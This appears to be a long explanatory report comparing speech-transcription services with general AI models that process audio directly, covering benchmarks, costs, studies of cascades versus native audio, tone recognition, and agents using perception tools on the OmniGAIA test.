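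The broadest public comparison is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that it covers 86 systems on 12 datasets and scores errors and speed by one set of rules. The team includes employees of NVIDIA, Mistral and OpenAI, which all make transcription models, but outsiders can reproduce the tests.

For live speech, the delay after the speaker stops matters more than total processing time. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live had an error rate of 4.0% and a delay of 0.40 seconds, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s August 2026 launch report. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming took first place for accuracy on 1 October with an error rate of 2.5% and a delay of 0.13 seconds, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026). Both sets of figures come from Artificial Analysis.

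Some live services return a first transcript and then revise it. In a June test by Artificial Analysis (2026), the previous Voxtral live model had an error rate of 9.6% in its first transcript and 5.3% in its final one, so an assistant that began to answer before the revision would have used a transcript with nearly twice as many errors. The live services in that test cost from 12 cents to $1.02 an hour.

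A supplier can also withdraw a service. OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027 and recommends GPT Transcribe for new projects. OpenAI's guide documents word-by-word timestamps only for the hosted version of Whisper, so developers who rely on them will have to find another source.

### What an hour of speech costs

The total cost includes both the transcription fee and the cost of having a general model read the transcript. In an ordinary chat, the general model processes the transcript and earlier messages again each time the user asks another question.

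Suppose a user uploads an hour of speech and asks ten questions about it. At 150 words a minute, the transcript has 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 produces the transcript for $0.24, and GLM 5.2, a text-only general model, answers the questions. Mistral sells access to GLM 5.2 for $1.40 per million input tokens, or $0.14 per million for *cached* input, which is text that Mistral has recently processed and kept ready.

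For comparison, imagine a general model with native audio that charges the same prices per token and, like Gemini, turns each second of sound into 32 tokens. The hour then takes up 115,200 tokens. Equal token prices are an assumption, which isolates the effect of length. The questions and answers cost about the same either way, so the calculation leaves them out. The first question costs:

```
transcript:  $0.24 + 12,000 × $1.40 / 1,000,000  =  $0.257
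audio:              115,200 × $1.40 / 1,000,000  =  $0.161
```

| Cost in cents | Transcript | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 25.7 | 16.1 |
| Each later question, cached | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Each later question, not cached | 1.7 | 16.1 |
| Ten questions, cached | 27.2 | 30.6 |
| Ten questions, not cached | 40.8 | 161.3 |

Audio is cheaper for a single question. Without caching, the transcript becomes cheaper at the second question, but caching delays this until the eighth. Caching therefore removes most of the transcript's price advantage, as long as the questions come while the company still has the material cached.

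The result depends on the supplier and the encoder. With Microsoft's 10-cent transcription, the transcript would be cheaper from the first question, at 11.7 cents. But a model that used Voxtral's 12.5 tokens a second would need only 45,000 tokens for the hour of audio, and ten cached questions about it would cost 12 cents, less than half the price of the transcript route with Voxtral Small.

The price gap is larger for a real model with native audio. Mistral's *Voxtral Small* (2025) lists the general model at 0.4 cents per minute of audio and $0.10 per million tokens of text. Processing the hour-long recording once costs 24 cents as audio but about a tenth of a cent as a transcript. Voxtral Small also accepts at most 40 minutes of audio at once, so a developer would have to split the recording but could easily fit the whole transcript.

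Later questions cost less once the recording has been transcribed, whichever model did it. A developer could have a cheap general model transcribe the recording once and reuse the text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does this for about 7 cents, less than a third of Voxtral Small Transcribe 3's fee, with an error rate close to that of GPT Transcribe. Estimates of a general model's price are less stable than a specialist's fixed price per minute. In October, Artificial Analysis' *语音转文本 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the ranking, put Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 35 cents an hour. The prices of the Voxtral, Gemini and GPT transcription models were the same in both months.

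### General models that transcribe well

Specialists had a smaller lead at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that Scribe v2 came first with an error rate of 2.3%. Gemini 3 Pro came second with 2.9%, although Google had not trained it specifically for transcription. Voxtral Small, the general chat model, came third. In April, a new specialist from Microsoft entered in fourth place, behind Scribe v2 and two general models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

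By late November, several specialist models had error rates of 2.2% or less. The best general model in the ranking had 2.8%, which still beat GPT Transcribe. The ranking included no general Gemini model newer than version 3.1, so the specialists' lead over newer ones might be smaller. Even with equal error rates, specialists would still be faster and cheaper. Gemini 3.1 Pro took more than six minutes and cost over a dollar to transcribe an hour of audio, because it spent a lot of computation on reasoning that transcription hardly needs.

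Training a general model to process audio may also weaken its other abilities. Kong, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA, who studied this problem in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), point to Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that handles sound and images but does worse on many text tests than its text-only counterpart. Training on new kinds of data changes the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and reasoning, so the model can lose some of its existing abilities.

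The NVIDIA team built a general audio model, Audex, to avoid this loss. They started from Nemotron-Cascade-2, one of the company's text-only models, and added the encoder from Audio Flamingo 3, an earlier audio model. That encoder has the same architecture as Whisper large-v3 but also handles sounds other than speech. An adapter connects the encoder to the language model, as in Voxtral Transcribe 3, and the language model receives 25 signals per second. Audex can also produce speech and other sounds, because the team added tokens for them to its vocabulary.

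Kong and colleagues protected the model's text ability mainly by reusing the text data from Nemotron-Cascade-2's own later training and mixing it with audio, for a total of 320.5 billion text tokens and 157.4 billion audio tokens. They then ran reinforcement learning on text alone. In a final stage, the model produced its own answers in several subjects and learned from teacher models' corrections. To improve its transcription, they added noise and echo to clean recordings and kept the original transcripts as the correct answers.

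The scores below show each text-only model and its counterpart with audio:

| Text test | Qwen3, then Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron-Cascade-2, then Audex |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 85.0, then 73.7 | 92.4, then 91.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 66.0, then 59.2 | 87.2, then 85.3 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 62.2, then 52.4 | 82.9, then 77.8 |
| Questions about long documents (AA-LCR) | 51.8, then 11.0 | 39.1, then 39.3 |
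| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 22.8, then 23.4 | 50.2, then 48.2 |

Audex lost much less than Qwen3-Omni on most of these tests. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Qwen3-Omni also learned to process images and accepts shorter inputs than its text-only counterpart. The shorter input limit probably explains part of its collapse on long documents. Kong and colleagues describe Audex's own losses as marginal or absent, which is fair for most tests, but its score for following instructions fell by five points, and its success at finding a fact in a million tokens of text fell from 99.0% to 83.4%.

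On the Open ASR Leaderboard's recordings, Audex had an error rate of 6.8%, against 7.9% for Step-Audio R1.1 and 8.0% for Qwen3-Omni. All three are general audio models, so this result doesn't show that Audex would beat Voxtral Transcribe 3. On a seven-language version of FLEURS, Qwen3-Omni did better than Audex, with an error rate of 4.3% against 5.1%.

Delegation avoids the risk because a tool call leaves the general model's parameters unchanged. It is also the only choice for many developers. Kong and colleagues note that leading open models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 still work only with text. An outside developer who wanted to add audio input to one of them by NVIDIA's method would need text data as good as the data its makers used. NVIDIA had that data because it had built the original model. Mistral faced less of a problem when it turned its text models into transcribers, because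 Voxtral Transcribe 3's customers would have no reason to care if it became worse at mathematics.

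## Whether hearing the audio beats reading a transcript

General models with native audio often do no better with a recording than with its transcript, and sometimes do worse. A perfect listener would do at least as well with the recording, because it contains the same words along with tone, timing and background sound. Transcripts are still a poor basis for any question that isn't about the words.

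### One sentence with two correct responses

Suppose a shop's voice agent offers a customer an extended warranty, and the customer replies, "Oh absolutely, add that on." The agent should start the sign-up if the customer is sincere, but record a refusal if the customer is being sarcastic. The reply comes from VoxParity, the test used in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*. VoxParity has 183 scenarios that keep the words fixed and change only the sound.

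Because the transcript is identical in both cases, a model that has only the transcript has no basis for acting differently and will get one of the two calls wrong, however well it reasons.

Transcripts lose more than tone. In VoxParity, Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices, which can include someone coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background sounds. In one scenario, a medical monitor beeps while the caller agrees to let a utility company cut off the supply.

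Let *A* be the audio, *T* the transcript and *Y* the correct response. In information theory, the *mutual information* I(Y; A) measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the correct response, and I(Y; T) does the same for the transcript. Suppose the correct response depends only on whether a reply is sarcastic, half of such replies are, and the words don't show which. The initial uncertainty is then one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Hearing the audio removes all of it for a perfect listener, so I(Y; A) = 1, while the transcript removes none, so I(Y; T) = 0.

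The transcript can never have more information than the audio it came from. To see why, add up the information in *A* and *T* together, starting with either one:

```
I(Y; A, T) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; T | A)
I(Y; A, T) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; A | T)
```

The term I(Y; T | A) is what the transcript adds for someone who already has the audio. The specialist computes *T* from *A* alone, so this term is zero, and therefore:

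```
I(Y; A) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; A | T)
```

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y; T) is at most I(Y; A). The two are equal when the transcript keeps everything in the audio that matters for the answer. An accurate transcript does this for a question such as "Which product did the caller mention?"

The argument fails if the specialist receives anything besides the audio, such as the staff list that would have helped with Ana's name in the meeting example. But developers could also give that list to a general model with native audio.

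### Why a real model may do better with the text

The inequality applies to a listener who extracts all the information in the sound, but a general model might mishear a number that a specialist would transcribe correctly.

Suppose a caller says either "fifteen" or "fifty", with equal probability. The specialist transcribes the number correctly 99% of the time, and the general model recognises it from the audio 90% of the time. Suppose also that the general model recognises sarcasm 80% of the time. For a choice between two equally likely answers, a source that is right with probability *p* provides this many bits:

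```
1 + p × log2(p) + (1 - p) × log2(1 - p)
```

| The answer depends on | Perfect listener | Specialist's transcript | General model's own hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere or sarcastic tone | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| "Fifteen" or "fifty" | 1 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The perfect listener has the most information in both rows, as the inequality requires, but the general model should use the audio to judge the tone and the transcript to get the number.

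Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a general version of this idea. They define information relative to *V*, the set of prediction methods that a particular reader can use:

```
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y | X)
```

Here H_V(Y | X) is the average error of the best method in *V* when it has the input *X*, and H_V(Y) is the error without *X*. Error is measured as log loss, which is high when a method gives the true answer a low probability. If *V* includes every possible method, the difference between the two errors is ordinary mutual information. If *V* is limited, processing the input can *increase* the usable information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Transcription can help in the same way if a model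 handles text better than sound.

A transcript can help a model even when that model wrote it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write thorough reviews of long recordings and of scientific papers supplied as page images. The model either reviewed the source directly or first transcribed it and then wrote the review from the transcript alone. GPT-5.4 checked each review against about 50 facts from the source and listed any claims that the source didn't support.

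For a 42-minute talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the review written directly from the recording covered 32 of 51 facts and made 13 unsupported claims. The review written from the transcript covered 49 facts and made 3 unsupported claims. Transcribing first improved coverage in 16 of 21 tasks and reduced unsupported claims in 18. Average coverage rose by about 12 percentage points.

All 19 facts missing from the direct review were in the model's own transcript, so it had not misheard the talk. Li and Shi conclude that one response leaves too little room to take in a long source, organise it and write a full review. Allowing the model much more reasoning did not help, because it used that reasoning to plan the review. Asking for a transcript and a review in the same response usually did worse than two separate calls, and sometimes the model reached its output limit before starting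 the review.

Gemini's own transcripts may have had an advantage, because the reference transcripts came from the same model, but the direction of the result held on the four tasks where Li and Shi could use an independent transcription system instead. The method can also introduce errors of its own. When Claude reviewed a paper on heat pipes, the transcript mentioned only "Reference 2 (Cotter)", which is a real citation, but Claude added a year and a report number from memory.

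### Matching the language model

Many comparisons between audio and transcripts change the language model as well as the input. Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes audio directly, contains the language model Qwen2-7B. If a researcher compares Qwen2-Audio with a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the audio for the newer Qwen2.5-7B, any difference in the answers could come from the audio or from the better language model.

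Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, removed this problem by giving each cascade the same language model, or *backbone*, as the audio model it was compared with. Whisper large-v3 wrote the transcripts for these matched cascades:

| Audio model | Language model in its matched cascade |
|---|---|
| Ultravox v0.6 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2-7B |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Phi-4-mini |
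| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None, because the model is closed |

Billa tested the hypothesis that an audio model and its matched cascade will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, whenever the transcript contains everything relevant. Three tasks covered news topics, the sentiment of film reviews and common-sense questions, all read by synthetic voices. For contrast, Billa included two tasks where tone should matter, which were recognising emotions in dialogue from *Friends* and sarcasm in clips from television shows. A sixth task, open-ended trivia, was used only to measure accuracy. The study used 6,300 test items and 27,300 audio files in total.

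The table shows accuracy on clean audio. The cascade in the first column of results uses Qwen2.5-7B, so it is *not* matched to any of the audio models:

| Task | Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Common sense | 79.3% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 80.2% |
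| Emotion | 51.8% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 30.2% | 51.9% |
| Sarcasm | 60.0% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 68.1% |

Ultravox is almost nine points behind this cascade on common-sense questions, but most of that gap came from the language model rather than from how Ultravox handles audio. When Billa compared Ultravox with its matched cascade, there was no statistically significant difference in how often the two were wrong.

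Similar scores don't prove that two systems work in the same way, because they could succeed on different questions. Billa therefore compared individual answers using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

With four equally common news topics, two systems that chose at random would agree 25% of the time. If they agreed 95% of the time, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.93. Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.75 on sentiment and 0.78 on common-sense questions, where Ultravox and the unmatched cascade had 0.65.

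When both systems misclassified a news story, they also chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared errors, the transcription was correct but the language model still misclassified the story. Other shared errors came from mishearing. In a question about a mountie (a Canadian police officer) at a subway station, both systems misheard the word as "Amante", lost the clue to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

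The hypothesis held better for some models than for others. Qwen2-Audio's agreement with its matched cascade was only 0.54 on sentiment and close to zero on sarcasm. It clearly behaved differently from the cascade, but its accuracy on sarcasm was 52.8%, barely better than guessing. Of the models in the study, only Gemini clearly beat the cascade on sarcasm. It had no matched cascade, so its advantage could have come from the audio or from a stronger language model.

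### What happens in a noisy room

Billa also added background chatter to the synthetic recordings for the tasks that depend only on words. At the loudest level, 0 decibels, the chatter was as loud as the speaker. The unmatched Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task. On sentiment and common-sense questions, the audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points.

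The largest reversal was on sentiment. In clean audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of the cascade. With loud chatter, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, which put it 5.6 points behind. The paper's abstract highlights this 7.6-point swing, but it comes from one task and from a cascade with a different language model, so it doesn't meet the study's own standard for a fair comparison. It still shows that a model chosen for its score on clean recordings can be the wrong choice for a noisy call centre.

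A Korean experiment found the opposite. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, gave systems a written passage and a spoken question about it. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received the question as audio, with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B. The scores show how often the answer matched the correct one exactly:

| Noise | Cascade | Direct audio | Difference |
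|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 76.1% | 3.8 points |
| Speech and noise equally loud | 67.8% | 72.5% | 4.7 points |
| Noise 10 decibels louder than speech | 45.6% | 55.5% | 9.9 points |

A single wrong character in a transcript can change the meaning of a Korean question. In one example, Whisper transcribed a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar as one about the "first dynasty". The audio model could still answer correctly in some such cases. Warning the text model that its question might contain transcription errors did not reliably help.

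The two language models were only approximately matched. Given the original written question, with no transcription errors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.9%, still below the 76.1% that Qwen2.5-Omni scored from audio. Most of the difference on clean speech must therefore come from something other than transcription, probably Qwen2.5-Omni's extra training. That training doesn't obviously explain why the gap grew so much in heavy noise, so the results in noise are better evidence for direct audio.

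Several differences could explain why these results conflict with Billa's. Jung and Choi used a newer audio model, another language and a wider range of noise than chatter alone. Their systems also had a written passage, which might help an audio model work out an unclear word. Both studies used synthetic speech in their noise tests, so neither shows which arrangement is better for a real conversation in a busy room.

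### Transcripts inside audio models

If Ultravox behaves so much like a cascade, it might be producing something like a transcript internally. Billa looked for one using the *logit lens*. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. A final step then converts the last layer's numbers into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies this step to earlier layers too, which gives a rough reading in words of what the model is computing partway through.

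Ultravox, which behaved more like a cascade than Qwen2-Audio, also had the clearer internal transcript. None of the words the lens produced at Ultravox's first layer appeared in the correct transcript, but 34% did at the last of its 32 layers. Where the speaker had mentioned the House of Commons on "April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". Qwen2-Audio reached only 23%, and its output was a fragmented mix of languages.

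Billa then gave the text from Ultravox's last layer to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, with the same instructions. On news topics, Llama's answers agreed with Ultravox's almost perfectly (0.94), because a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, agreement was only 0.14 and Llama's accuracy was 51.3%, close to guessing. A rough internal transcript can easily lose a "not", which matters much more for sentiment than for topic. The lens may also miss text that the model represents in another form, so this result doesn't prove that Ultravox itself has lost the word.

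The logit lens shows that text is present but not that the model needs it. To test this, Billa used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Suppose that a simple formula can predict the first word of a recording from the numbers in one layer. LEACE changes those numbers just enough that no formula of that type, a weighted sum, can predict it any longer, and leaves the rest as intact as possible. Billa did this at nine layers while the model was answering. As controls, the same procedure removed either a random part of the signal of equal size or the part that predicts pitch and loudness:

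| What was removed from Ultravox | News topics | Sentiment | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Information about words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| A random part of equal size | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% | 51.2% |
| Pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% | 53.2% |

Billa concludes that the models depend on an internal form of text. But sentiment has only two possible answers, so a model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess and be right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that it stopped giving usable answers. This is plausible because the erasure continued while the model wrote its answer, and writing also requires information about words. The experiment shows that the model cannot work without this part of its signal, but not whether it needs that part to understand speech, to write a reply, or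 both.

As the last row shows, Ultravox made little use of the information it had about the speaker's voice. Pitch and loudness were still measurable in its final layers, but removing them lowered its accuracy on emotion and sarcasm by only three or four points.

Training can change how much of an audio signal a language model uses. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, argues that a model trained mainly on text learns to use only the parts of the signal that resemble text. Ultravox named the emotion in a recording correctly only 17.3% of the time, about as often as guessing among the six options. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was right 56% of the time. After a little extra training on emotion, which changed the language model but not the audio encoder, Ultravox's own accuracy rose to 61.8%, so the encoder was already supplying the information.

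### AudioJev and decisions without a transcript

Many applications need only a quick choice from a short list, such as which department should take a call or whether an alarm is ringing. In *AudioJev*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a small general model with native audio, to make such choices. The resulting model takes a recording, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer in a single step, without producing a transcript or an explanation.

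They compared it with several cascades that used Whisper large-v3. The most informative comparison is between the original Omni 3B and a text version of the same model that read Whisper's transcripts, because this comes close to matching the language model:

| Test | Omni 3B, audio | Omni 3B, transcript | AudioJev, audio | Qwen3.5-4B, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, sound and music (MMAU) | 68.6% | 55.2% | 68.9% | 60.7% |
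| Reasoning about mixed audio (MMAR) | 53.5% | 44.3% | 55.3% | 52.2% |
| Understanding speech (MMSU) | 60.1% | 57.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% |
| Purpose of a spoken command (SLURP) | 85.4% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Purpose of a request, six language varieties (MINDS) | 84.7% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 93.6% |

Direct audio has a 13-point advantage over a transcript on MMAU, where many questions concern music or sounds that a transcript leaves out. The advantage shrinks to three points on speech and less than one on spoken commands. On MINDS, the transcript is ahead by four points, and even AudioJev does slightly worse than the untrained text model. These results are what we would expect from the information argument once real models replace the perfect listener. Audio helps with questions that the words alone can't answer, while a specialist's transcript can help with the rest.

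AudioJev's own training added almost nothing on MMAU, so its lead over the cascades there comes from the original model. The training helped much more with spoken commands, but it included other recordings from the same collection, an advantage that the text models didn't have.

On 100 questions, AudioJev took an average of 62.4 milliseconds, about nineteen times as fast as the fastest cascade, which took 1,206.9. Whisper accounted for 1,177.8 milliseconds of the cascade's time. A few slow transcriptions raised that average considerably. By the median, AudioJev was about nine times as fast, at 59.6 milliseconds against 557.3. The slowest cases may matter more for a voice agent than the average or the median. One cascade request in twenty took over seven seconds, whereas 95% of AudioJev's finished within 85 milliseconds.

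Whisper large-v3 ran on the researchers' own hardware. A faster transcription model would narrow the speed gap, and so would reusing the transcript. Once the transcript existed, the cascade's text model, Laya English, took 29.1 milliseconds, less than half of AudioJev's time. At those speeds, the cascade's total time would catch up with AudioJev's after 36 questions about the same recording. But Laya English scored only 38.7% on MMAU. With the more accurate Qwen3.5-4B, the cascade took 1,389.1 milliseconds in total, which implies about 200 milliseconds for reading alone, so it would never catch up.

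AudioJev also has limits that a transcript would not impose. It can only choose from the answers it receives, so a caller with an unexpected request will still get one of the listed options. Its choice can also depend on the order of the list. Lv and colleagues trained the model on pairs of identical questions with the answers rearranged, which made its probabilities more stable, but a random rearrangement still changed its answer to 13% of the MMAU questions. As with native audio in general, there may be no transcript for checking a decision.

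### Whether models act on tone

General-audio tests such as MMAU include many questions about sounds that are easy to name, but tone of voice is harder. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on recordings in which actors read neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with different emotions. From the audio alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right emotion 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. On laughter, sighs and other sounds without words, it scored 15.7%, less than half of what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

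More attention to tone can also produce new errors. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni lines from English-language sitcoms, first as text and then as text with audio. With the audio, it missed less sarcasm (a drop equal to 7.5% of all clips) but wrongly flagged more sincere lines as sarcastic (a rise of 9.8%). The false alarms tended to have raised pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic lines in that collection were generally lower in pitch than the sincere ones. The researchers then altered only the pitch and pauses in sincere recordings that the models had judged correctly, which produced false alarms in up to 60% of them. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was susceptible to the same changes.

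*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* reports that, in the warranty example, 13 of 27 audio models identified the customer's sarcastic tone when asked about it directly. All 13, including the four with the best overall scores, started the sign-up anyway.

VoxParity also tests whether sound affects a model's actions in general. Each model runs once on the audio and once on the exact transcript, and passes if its actions change more than those of a cascade, which barely change. Of the 23 models, 11 passed. For the four best models, recognising every cue would have raised the score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always choosing the right action would have raised it by 0.28.

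When a scenario included instructions for handling a caller who sounded upset or confused, the leading models used emotional cues much more than the cascade did. Without those instructions, they showed no measurable advantage. Developers can therefore improve a voice agent by specifying how it should respond to a caller's tone.

Describing the voice in words also helped. When an added note said, for example, that the caller sounded strongly sarcastic, gpt-oss-120b, which cannot process audio, chose the right action in 76% of the cases where sound mattered. The best audio model without such notes did so in 57%. The notes came from the instructions used to create the synthetic voices, so they were more reliable than anything a specialist could infer from a real call. A transcription service would have to recognise the tone correctly and convey how strong it was.

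## What happens when agents get perception tools

The audio comparisons so far mostly involved one recording and one response. An agent takes many steps, so it can return to a recording and ask about something it missed, if it notices the gap and asks the right question. Two experiments from 2026 tested agents on longer tasks, one with tools that answer questions about sound and images and the other with tools that measure a scene.

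### The bridge at Joliet

*OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 360 tasks. Each starts from a video with sound, or from an image and a separate audio recording. The videos last between 20 seconds and 39 minutes. The model has to combine what it sees and hears with facts from the web, sometimes do a calculation, and answer in its own words. Language models drafted the questions and replaced key names with vague descriptions, so that the model being tested would have to work through every step. Three reviewers with graduate-level training in computer science checked the questions against the recordings.

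In one task, a visitor to the Joliet Iron Works, a historic site in Illinois, sees a movable bridge in the distance and says it reminds him of one in the film *The Blues Brothers*. The question asks for the bridge's name and its age when filming began in July 1979. The bridge is the Ruby Street Bridge, which opened in 1935 and was 44 years old then.

Qwen3-Omni, a small open model, used no tools. It associated the film with Chicago and answered "LaSalle Street Bridge, 51". OmniAtlas, a version of Qwen3-Omni that Li and colleagues trained to use tools, correctly described both the site and the visitor's remark. It then searched for the LaSalle Street Bridge, found a construction date of 1885 and ran code to calculate an age of 94 years. Gemini 3 Pro searched for the iron works first, found that the Ruby Street Bridge was next to it, and confirmed both dates before subtracting. OmniAtlas had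 enough information from the video to do the same, but it never searched for bridges near Joliet.

### Hearing and seeing through another model

In the main test, every model received the media directly and could also search the web, read pages and run code. Li and colleagues then removed a model's direct access to sound, to images and video, or to both, and supplied question-answering tools instead. The audio tool takes a file and a question and returns a text answer. The vision tool does the same for pictures. Each tool runs a general model instructed to use only one kind of input and to report when it cannot determine the answer.

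Gemini 3 Flash, the strong model in this experiment, called another copy of Gemini 3 Flash. The underlying perception therefore stayed the same, and only the route to it changed:

| Gemini 3 Flash's access to the media | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.2% | 46.9% | 37.2% | 51.7% | 4.4 |
| Sound through a tool | 60.7% | 48.8% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 7.6 |
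| Images and video through a tool | 50.0% | 43.1% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 6.8 |
| Both through tools | 52.5% | 46.9% | 35.9% | 46.4% | 9.4 |

Direct access gave the best overall score with the fewest calls. Moving sound to a tool lowered the score by 1.7 points, or six tasks out of 360, which could easily be due to chance. Moving images and video to a tool lowered it by 8.4 points. Oddly, the model in the last row, which had no direct access to sound, images or video, scored slightly higher than the one with direct access to sound only. The difference is 11 tasks, so it may also be due to chance.

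Li and colleagues measured resource use only in tool calls. Dividing calls by accuracy gives 8.5 calls per correct answer with direct access and 20.3 with both tools. These figures don't convert simply into money, because each perception call runs a second model, while a model with direct access has to fit the whole file into its own input.

For the weaker models, Qwen3-Omni always did the perceiving, either directly or as the tool:

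| Agent | Access to the media | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Direct | 19.7% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 13.3% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Sound through a tool | 24.6% | 15.0% | 3.9% | 15.8% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Images and video through a tool | 18.0% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 12.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Both through tools | 23.8% | 11.9% | 7.7% | 15.0% | 2.0 |
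| Qwen3-VL (text and vision) | Sound through a tool | 24.6% | 18.1% | 7.7% | 18.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 (text only) | Both through tools | 32.8% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 17.2% | 2.3 |

Here tools helped a little in most cases. Even the text-only Qwen3 scored higher than Qwen3-Omni did on its own, and since Qwen3 depended on Qwen3-Omni for everything it learned about the media, better hearing or sight can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Qwen3 used tools more. Qwen3-Omni with direct access to the media made only one tool call in every five tasks, although the questions were designed to require outside facts.

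Li and colleagues conclude that perception tools help weak agents on easy and medium tasks but harm them on hard ones. The claim about hard tasks has little support. The percentages imply 78 hard tasks, of which Qwen3-Omni solved seven with direct access and the agents with tools solved three to six.

### Perception or planning

A language model also read the failed attempts and labelled each with one or more causes. For Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate for ineffective tool use was 35.3%, more than twice the rates for misperceived images (15.3%) and misheard audio (14.4%). For Qwen3-Omni, the rates were 81.1% for ineffective tool use, 79.7% for faulty reasoning, and about 33% for each kind of perception error. The training that produced OmniAtlas raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 13.3% to 20.8%. It cut ineffective tool use to 59.4% but reduced each kind of perception error by at most two points.

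*Omni-Decision* (2026) offers cleaner evidence, because its experiments replaced the planner and the perception model separately on the same 360 tasks. The planner reads only text and calls the perception model as a tool:

| Planner | Perception model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Omni | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | 13.9% |

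Replacing Qwen3-Omni with a better model for planning alone added 50 points, while replacing it with a much better one for perception alone added less than one point. Most failures on OmniGAIA therefore come from planning, at least for weak agents. The perceptual facts these questions depend on may also be fairly simple, such as the name of the site in the Joliet video.

Perception matters more when the task is to find or count things in a picture. In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a set of vision, search and coding tools for general models. They then had another model diagnose 9,893 failures by a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Incorrect tool output caused 75% of the failures in counting and locating objects, and pictures with more than 25 objects were especially difficult. On tasks that involved web search, the most common cause of failure was that the model didn't call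 a tool when it should have (49%).

### Agents that take the files apart

Li and colleagues recommend direct perception as the default for capable agents, but a different kind of tool use has since produced better results. In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on OmniGAIA inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.4 accepted text and images but not sound or video. It received only the question and the file locations, and could run media software, search the web and install whatever else it needed. At its highest reasoning setting it scored 75.0%, compared with 66.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the study's best model with native audio and video input.

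Coding agents in the study extracted frames, transcribed speech with programs such as Whisper, and examined only the parts they needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 41 tool calls per task on OmniGAIA, but across four tests the coding agents processed far fewer tokens than the models that took in whole files, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the number of tokens processed. Reasoning also mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.4 scored only 55.0% at its lowest reasoning setting.

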